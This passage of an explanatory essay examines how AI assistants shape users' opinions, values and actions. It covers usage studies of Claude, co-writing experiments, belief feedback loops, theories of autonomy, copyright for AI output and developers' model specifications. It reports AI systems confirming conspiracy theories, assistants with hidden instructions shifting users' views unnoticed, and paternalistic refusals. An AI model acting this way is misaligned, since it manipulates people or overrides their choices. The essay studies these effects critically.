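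| Value judgements | The user systematically leaves moral judgement to the model | 0.01–0.1% | None found |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | 0.01–0.1% | 0.018% |

The last column also covers cases of moderate potential, so it isn't a fraction of the column before it.

The risk was concentrated in personal matters. Moderate or severe risk appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those about health or about society and culture, and under 1% of those about software, which made up roughly 40% of use. In one pattern, people had Claude write their romantic messages over 50 to 100 exchanges or more. Claude supplied the words, emojis and timing ("wait 3-4 hours"), and people sent the messages almost unchanged and came back for the next one.

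### Why potential harm isn't observed harm

Sharma and colleagues use a visit to the doctor to explain the potential for disempowerment. A doctor controls what patients can take and shapes how they understand their illness, so every visit could disempower them. Whether it does depends on whether the doctor acts in the patient's interest. Someone who asks Claude whether they behaved badly at a wedding is delegating a moral judgement, but the answer may be exactly what they would have concluded themselves with more time. The researchers can't tell whether it is, because a transcript usually doesn't show the person's values.

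They therefore looked for signs in the conversation that something had gone wrong. Some people had sent a message that Claude drafted and then returned to say "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition". Others had acted on a conspiracy theory that Claude had confirmed, for example by ending a relationship, and most of them still believed the theory.

The team regards these counts as a lower bound, because someone who regrets a break-up message a week later has little reason to go back and tell the model. But regret is an imperfect sign, since people also regret messages they wrote themselves, especially when the reply is unkind, and the logs can't show how often this happens.

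The ratings for potential are uncertain too. Opus 4.5 came within one level of a human rater more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels, and this measure counts "severe" and "moderate" as agreement. Small error rates also matter because severe cases are rare. If the system wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those errors would produce a rate of 0.05%, two-thirds of the figure for beliefs. The first filter also lost a little over 10% of the relevant conversations, which would lower the measured rates.

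### What users liked

In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down, those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions got a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share was also above average when there were signs that a belief had actually been distorted, which makes sense if people don't know they have been misled. It was well below average when there were signs of a distorted value judgement or action, since those signs often included regret.

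Röttger's writers likewise often preferred paragraphs that misrepresented them. Training models on such approval risks rewarding the wrong thing, so Sharma and colleagues tested a model that Anthropic had trained to predict which replies are better. On 360 prompts chosen to provoke disempowering replies, selecting the replies the model scored highest did not much change how common disempowering replies were.

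Among the rated conversations, the share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025. It rose even within the riskiest subjects, so a change in what people talked about can't fully explain it. But people who give a thumbs up or down aren't typical users, and the mix of conversations they rate may have changed. As models make fewer plain errors, fewer people will rate a conversation to complain about one, so personal conversations will make up more of the rated ones.

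Few people ask Claude outright to make political decisions for them. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that 5.75% of US conversations on Claude.ai touched on politics, public policy or social issues, but only about 0.01%, or at most about 25 in a sample of 250,000, asked whom or what to vote for. This is only partly reassuring, because the people whose opinions shifted in the co-writing experiments hadn't asked the assistant for an opinion either.

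### Model words in human speech

If models influence people, the effects should also appear outside their chats with the models. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura and colleagues (2024) treated the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 as a natural experiment, a change in people's circumstances that no researcher arranged. They searched more than a million hours of recorded speech for words that ChatGPT uses unusually often, such as "delve", and found a measurable shift in how often people used them spontaneously after the release.

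ChatGPT reached everyone at once, leaving no similar population without it to compare with, so the result depends on an estimate of how often people would have used words like "delve" without ChatGPT. Speech is still better evidence of influence than writing, because a rise in "delve" in writing may only mean that people are pasting in more of ChatGPT's text.

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia*, compared more than 30,000 papers with 1,000 talks from machine-learning conferences. Words typical of language models, such as "significant", had become more common in both the abstracts and the talks. But researchers usually present papers they have already written, so a speaker may be repeating an abstract that a model polished.

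### The feedback loop

Picking up a word doesn't mean picking up an opinion. Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, make the stronger claim that models and people could confirm each other's beliefs until a whole population settles on false ones. The loop has four steps:

1. A model learns what people believe from what they have written.
2. Its answers repeat those beliefs, and users become surer of them.
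3. Users write more text that expresses the beliefs, some of it with the model's help.
4. Developers train the next model on that text, and the loop starts again.

Some of the material for the last step is already public. For instance, some conferences publish AI-written peer reviews, which later models can be trained on.

Beliefs can grow stronger in this way without anyone lying, if people count the same evidence more than once. As an invented example, suppose a town's residents think the odds are 3 to 2 (60%) that hardly anyone would use the library on a Sunday, based on one old newspaper story. A model trained on their letters gives the same answer, and they treat it as independent evidence of equal weight. The odds become (3 × 3) to (2 × 2), or 9 to 4 (69%). If they treat the next model's answer the same way, the odds become 27 to 8 (77%), although nobody has counted any visitors. This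 loop stops if residents recognise that the answer comes from their own letters, or if someone counts the visitors on a Sunday.

Glickman and Sharot's experiments with faces covered one turn of a feedback loop between people and AI. Qiu and colleagues modeled the whole loop mathematically and also studied real conversations with OpenAI's GPT models. The variety of ideas in those conversations fell suddenly after OpenAI released new versions, and it stayed lower. Qiu and colleagues call this the first real-world evidence of a feedback loop that reinforces users' beliefs.

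The drop is consistent with a loop, but it has other possible explanations. A new version can attract different users or prompt different follow-up questions, and people may discuss fewer ideas without believing anything more firmly. To show that beliefs had hardened, researchers would need to know what the same users thought before and after the release, which the logs don't record. The timing also supports only the first half of the loop, in which the model influences its users. The second half would require developers to train a later model on what those users later wrote, which takes far longer than the sudden drop did.

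## Arguments about authorship, autonomy and how a model should behave

A log of the resident's whole session, including her opinion before and after, might show that the assistant's suggestions turned her against Sunday opening. It still wouldn't establish whether the new opinion is her own. That depends on what makes a thought or a value someone's own, which philosophers were debating long before language models existed. Courts face a related problem when they decide who owns a text, as do AI developers when they decide how a model should treat the person it is writing with.

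### Thinking with a notebook

Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The extended mind*, argued that some thinking takes place outside the head. In the video game Tetris, for example, players fit falling shapes together. They often press a button to turn a shape and see whether it fits, because that is quicker than imagining the turn. If imagining the turn is part of thinking, Clark and Chalmers see no good reason to exclude turning the shape on the screen, which does the same job.

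Clark and Chalmers make the same argument about beliefs. Inga wants to visit a museum and remembers its address. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks the address up in a notebook he carries everywhere. We would normally say that Inga believed the museum was at that address even before she recalled it. The notebook entry guides Otto's actions in the same way, so Clark and Chalmers conclude that he also believed it before he opened the notebook. They write that "it just happens that this information lies beyond the skin" (quoted in Philosophy Now's *The Notebook*).

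Clark and Chalmers don't count every source of information as part of the mind. In their example, Otto's notebook counts because he always has it with him, finds information in it easily and trusts that information without checking. He also wrote each entry because he had consciously accepted it, but Clark and Chalmers left open whether a belief requires such acceptance.

An assistant can be as available and as trusted as the notebook. One participant in *Reactive Writers* began accepting suggestions before reaching the end of them. But nobody has accepted a sentence before the model generates it. If belief doesn't require that earlier acceptance, a person who trusts an assistant completely already believes whatever it is going to answer, even on subjects they have never thought about, which is hard to accept. It is more plausible to treat the model as part of how the person thinks, like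 the Tetris button, than to treat its output as something they believed all along.

### A tool with tendencies of its own

Clark applied the idea to generative AI in *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025). He writes that "it is our basic nature to build hybrid thinking systems", which combine the brain with outside resources, and that recognising this should change how we see the threats and promises of AI. If he is right, testing ChatGPT users without ChatGPT, as the Boston researchers did, is a little like testing Otto without his notebook. Such a test is useful for learning how people would manage if they lost the tool, but it doesn't measure how well they think when they have it.

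The obvious objection is that Otto's notebook contains only what Otto put there, whereas a model has tendencies from its training data and its developer. In the *Philosophy Now* story, Otto's nephew replaces the notebook with a laptop and installs a search program. Otto copies in all his old entries, but a program someone else wrote now finds them. A writer who uses a generative model doesn't supply the entries either. Indian writers who used GPT-4o received suggestions about pizza and Christmas, although nobody had told the model to favour Western examples.

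Clark's view of human nature supplies a reply. People learn their language, stock phrases and methods of arithmetic from others, and then think with them. If a resource had to be free of other people's influence to count as part of someone's mind, very little of anyone's mind would qualify. Clark has also answered the related objection that a tool isn't part of the mind because the person makes the final decision. Most parts of the brain don't make final decisions either, so that rule would exclude them too.

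The reply succeeds against the claim that a tool can't be part of someone's thinking because others shaped it, but it is weaker against the worry about control. A company can change a model overnight, or give it a hidden instruction for one group of users, and nobody can do that to the English language. The conditions that make Otto's notebook part of his mind also make the problem of control worse, because a person who trusts a tool without checking it won't notice when it changes.

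People can also disown influences that are part of their own minds, such as compulsions. So even if the assistant is part of the resident's thinking, her new opinion might not be hers in the sense that matters to her.

Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024) argue in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence* that writing with a model needs its own category. They call it "midtended" because it falls between creation that a person directs from within and thinking that extends into a tool. They consider it closer to thinking with another person than to using a notebook, though not the same as either. This account fits the sessions in *Reactive Writers*, where people formed intentions while reading suggestions, better than it fits cyborgism's ideal of a person who does all the steering.

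### When a changed opinion is still one's own

On one account of autonomy, a value is a person's own if they endorse it when they think about it. In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave the example of an unwilling addict, who wants a drug but also wants not to want it. The craving moves the addict, but the addict doesn't endorse it. On this account, how the desire began doesn't matter.

The philosopher John Christman argued in 1991 that whether a value is a person's own depends on how it formed. Roughly, the value is theirs if they would not have resisted the way it formed, had they been paying attention and thinking clearly.

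The table applies both accounts to four ways in which the resident might have come to oppose Sunday opening.

| What happened | Her own, by endorsement? | Her own, by history? |
|---|---|---|
| She read the council's accounts, and still agrees with her conclusion | Yes | Yes |
| An assistant with secret instructions supplied the arguments; she would object to that, but agrees with the conclusion on reflection | Yes | No |
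| A neighbour persuaded her in a fair discussion, but the opinion now clashes with what she cares about | No | Yes |
| She accepted one-sided suggestions in a hurry and regrets both the opinion and how she got it | No | No |

The second row describes many writers in the opinion experiments. Their views moved by up to about half a point on a five-point scale, and most of them did not notice.

Relying on the resident's endorsement is a problem because the assistant has just changed how she thinks. If she now thinks of heating bills before people with weekday jobs, she will do the same when she reconsiders. Jakesch and colleagues found that their assistants even changed what people remembered believing beforehand. A person can therefore endorse an opinion because the assistant influenced them.

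The historical account avoids this but depends on how someone describes the process. The resident might accept "a tool that offered ideas I was free to reject" and resist "a tool that somebody had told to argue against me", though both can be true of the same session. The account may also be too demanding. Many people hold opinions that began with a parent's remark or a one-sided newspaper, and would object to some of those influences if they looked closely.

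An opinion formed under a hidden influence can still become a person's own, though. If the resident learns about the secret instruction, reads the council's accounts and still thinks the heating costs too much, her opinion now rests on a process she accepts, and it counts as hers under both theories. This is a good reason to tell people about an influence even when telling them doesn't change their minds.

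Williams-Ceci and colleagues told some participants about the bias right after they had written, and the shift in opinion remained. Those participants may have endorsed their new opinions, or they may have been unable to undo a change they resented. It would have helped to ask them whether they still stood by the opinion now that they knew about the bias, and whether they objected to how they had come to hold it. The two accounts disagree about people who would answer yes to both questions.

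### Learning from a human editor

Human editors change people's opinions too. If a newspaper editor calls the resident and convinces her that heating the building would cost more than she thought, hardly anyone would deny that the new opinion is hers.

An editor differs from a model partly because the writer knows whom she is dealing with. She can ask why the editor objects to Sunday opening, and a good reply may change the editor's mind. When the consultants challenged GPT-4's choice of brand, it often apologized and repeated the same recommendation. An editor also usually reads a draft after the writer has worked out what to say, while an inline suggestion can arrive before she has finished the thought. A co-author also signs the text, so both of them have to answer for its mistakes.

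A model also differs from a human editor in scale. A thousand editors will influence a thousand writers in different ways, but if those writers all use the same model, it may influence them all in the same way. In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's statement of how it wants Claude to behave, Askell and Carlsmith give this as a reason for Claude to be careful about promoting its own views.

Neither difference depends on the editor being human. An editor secretly paid by a group that wants to close libraries would fail the historical test, as the secretly instructed assistant does. A model that comments on a finished draft and gives its reasons is much closer to an ordinary editor, though the problem of scale remains.

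### What copyright protects

American copyright law protects an author's expression of an idea, not the idea itself, and requires the author to be human. It doesn't depend on either account of autonomy.

The U.S. Copyright Office's position, summarised in *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (2025), is that copyright can cover AI output only where a person has determined enough of its expressive elements. This can happen when a person's own work remains perceptible in the output, or when a person creatively arranges or modifies the output. Sidley's *U.S. Copyright Office Issues Report on Artificial Intelligence and Copyrightability* explains that a work does not lose protection merely because AI assisted in making it.

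The US Copyright Office holds that prompts alone are not enough to make a user the author of a generated work. Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2* describes the Office's example, a generated picture of a cat in a robe. The picture included things specified in the prompt, but the system determined the cat's breed, colouring, pose and expression, and added clothes under the robe and a misplaced human hand. The Office concluded that the prompt had not controlled how the system turned words into a picture. It also rejected the argument that revising a prompt many times makes the user the author.

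That argument is central to a lawsuit by Jason Allen, who made the picture *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* with the image generator Midjourney and says he entered at least 624 prompts. In August 2025 he asked a federal court in Colorado to rule in his favour, according to the Artificial Inventor Project's timeline *Allen v Perlmutter*, which lists no ruling. In January 2026 the government opposed his request and asked for judgment in its own favour (U.S. Copyright Office, *Defendants’ Response to Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment*).

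Allen's argument has some force. A wildlife photographer doesn't choose a bird's pose either, and may take hundreds of pictures to get one worth keeping, yet copyright protects the photograph. The usual answer is that the photographer chooses the position, the framing and the moment, and the camera records what is there. Someone who revises a prompt gets another picture to accept or reject, without deciding how the system fills in the rest. The same reasoning would weaken the copyright claim of someone who wrote a story in Loom only by choosing among continuations, however many choices they made. Their claim would be stronger if they also rewrote passages or arranged them creatively.

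The clearest appeal ruling came in March 2025, when a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the refusal to register copyright in a picture because Stephen Thaler, the applicant, had named his machine as its only author. The court didn't have to decide how much a person must contribute when person and machine work together.

Reed Smith's *This is not the defense you’re looking for* describes the reverse case, in which a defendant who had copied a person's work argued that AI could have produced it anyway. The court rejected this argument because it would limit protection to works that no human or machine could recreate. How a work was actually made matters in copyright, regardless of how else it could have been made.

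Under these rules, a teacher cannot rely on copyright to judge who did the thinking in an essay. Of the two students described by Kim and colleagues, the one who typed every word has a strong claim to copyright, even though the model proposed the thesis. The other set every goal and constraint but left the wording to the model, and so has a much weaker claim, unless the essay contains wording that the student supplied.

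Copyright is also a poor guide to whether a text represents its writer. The resident could probably claim copyright in the paragraph a model tightened for her, since most of her wording survived, even though the edit weakened her demand.

### What developers tell their models

OpenAI and Anthropic publish long documents about how their models should behave, and both cover co-creation. OpenAI rewrote its document, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes it as organised around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and human agency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes facilitating agency as strengthening people's ability "to understand, choose and act for themselves".

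*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length a passage from the new Spec on how far a model should go beyond what someone asked for. OpenAI argues that a model that follows only the literal instruction, or tries only to win immediate approval, is not much use in situations the user didn't foresee, but that one that privately decides what the user "really" wants is "substituting its own judgment, risking paternalism or worse". OpenAI's example is an angry email the user might later regret sending. The model may raise that possibility, but it should not treat its guess about the user's second thoughts as "a decision the user has already made".

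Anthropic published its constitution for Claude in January 2026 and uses it in training. In it, Askell and Carlsmith write that someone who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably doesn't want radical changes, so substantive edits to the content would interpret the request too liberally. They also write that Claude can voice concerns about how a user wants something done but should respect the user's wishes.

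Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to offer balanced perspectives where relevant and to encourage independent thinking. Claude may influence people with evidence and sound arguments, but not in ways that bypass their reason. One warning sign is that the person would be upset to learn how Claude was trying to influence them. This is close to Christman's question about whether someone would have resisted the process.

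Askell and Carlsmith come closer to Frankfurt on reliance. They consider depending on Claude acceptable if the person "would endorse [it] on reflection". Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, but someone who has said they want to improve needs a different kind of help. They also compare trust in an AI to trust in a good doctor or an encyclopedia, which is healthy as long as it depends on how reliable the source is. Otto's unquestioning trust in his notebook would not be a safe model for trusting an assistant.

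OpenAI has promised not to optimise its models' replies for revenue or for time spent using them that doesn't benefit the user. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), written in March before the October revision, explains that users can steer a model's tone and even its point of view, but that only an explicit instruction should change its objectivity, so that the change stays visible. A year earlier, OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* said that models should avoid "steering users with an agenda".

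These documents describe what the companies want, which isn't always how their models behave. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers against more than 100 statements about how they should behave, and found compliance gaps of up to 20%. The judges were the developers' own models. Satisfying these judges is a fair minimum standard, but a judge model may miss the same things as the model that wrote the text.

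### Where the aims conflict

If the resident asks a model to clarify her hesitant sentence about Sunday opening, the easiest way is to remove her doubt about the cost. Following her request can therefore misrepresent her opinion, a conflict that Röttger and colleagues encountered when they tried to reduce distortion.

Askell and Carlsmith's rules on honesty cover what Claude itself asserts, so they don't settle this. Claude isn't lying when it writes a persuasive essay at a user's request, even if it disagrees with the essay. By the same reasoning, a letter that makes the resident sound surer than she is isn't mainly a problem of Claude's honesty. The main protection is the instruction not to interpret her request too liberally, which leaves a lot to judgement. A sensible compromise would be to make the edit and add a short note: "This drops your doubt about the cost. Do you want to keep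 it?" Such a note might work where general warnings failed, though too many notes would make the tool tiresome.

It is also hard to help someone reflect without steering them. OpenAI wants its model to raise consequences the user may have overlooked, but the one-sided assistants in the experiments did this too. Leaving out the heating bill can also influence the resident as much as mentioning it. A model could give arguments on both sides, but she may have asked for the case for Sunday opening because she already knows the case against. Giving every user both sides may also make letters more noncommittal, as heavy AI users' essays on money and happiness tended to be.

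Reliance raises a similar difficulty. A resident who wants one letter to the newspaper would probably be happy to let the model draft it. A student assigned the same letter as homework might be grateful for the draft tonight but regret it in the exam. A model that refuses for the student's own good has started making the student's decisions, but always supplying the draft may encourage a dependence the student wouldn't endorse. If the purpose isn't clear, the model has to ask or guess. This is a difficult case, and Mowshowitz complains that many of the new Spec's examples have such obvious answers that they give little guidance in difficult cases.

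Companies that build writing tools on these models also give them instructions, and some may want a tool to favour one side. Askell and Carlsmith allow such companies to change Claude's even-handed treatment of political topics, within limits that rule out deceiving users in harmful ways. A campaign group's letter-writing tool that openly argues for the group's cause seems to fall within those limits. A general writing aid with a hidden instruction to argue against Sunday opening would be much harder to defend, because its users would very likely be upset to find out.

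OpenAI has promised never to intentionally compromise objectivity through its own hidden instructions, but the promise covers only products it runs itself, such as ChatGPT. Another company's writing tool may use the same model under instructions that neither the writer nor OpenAI wrote. The writer can't then apply the historical test to their own opinion unless that company discloses the instructions.
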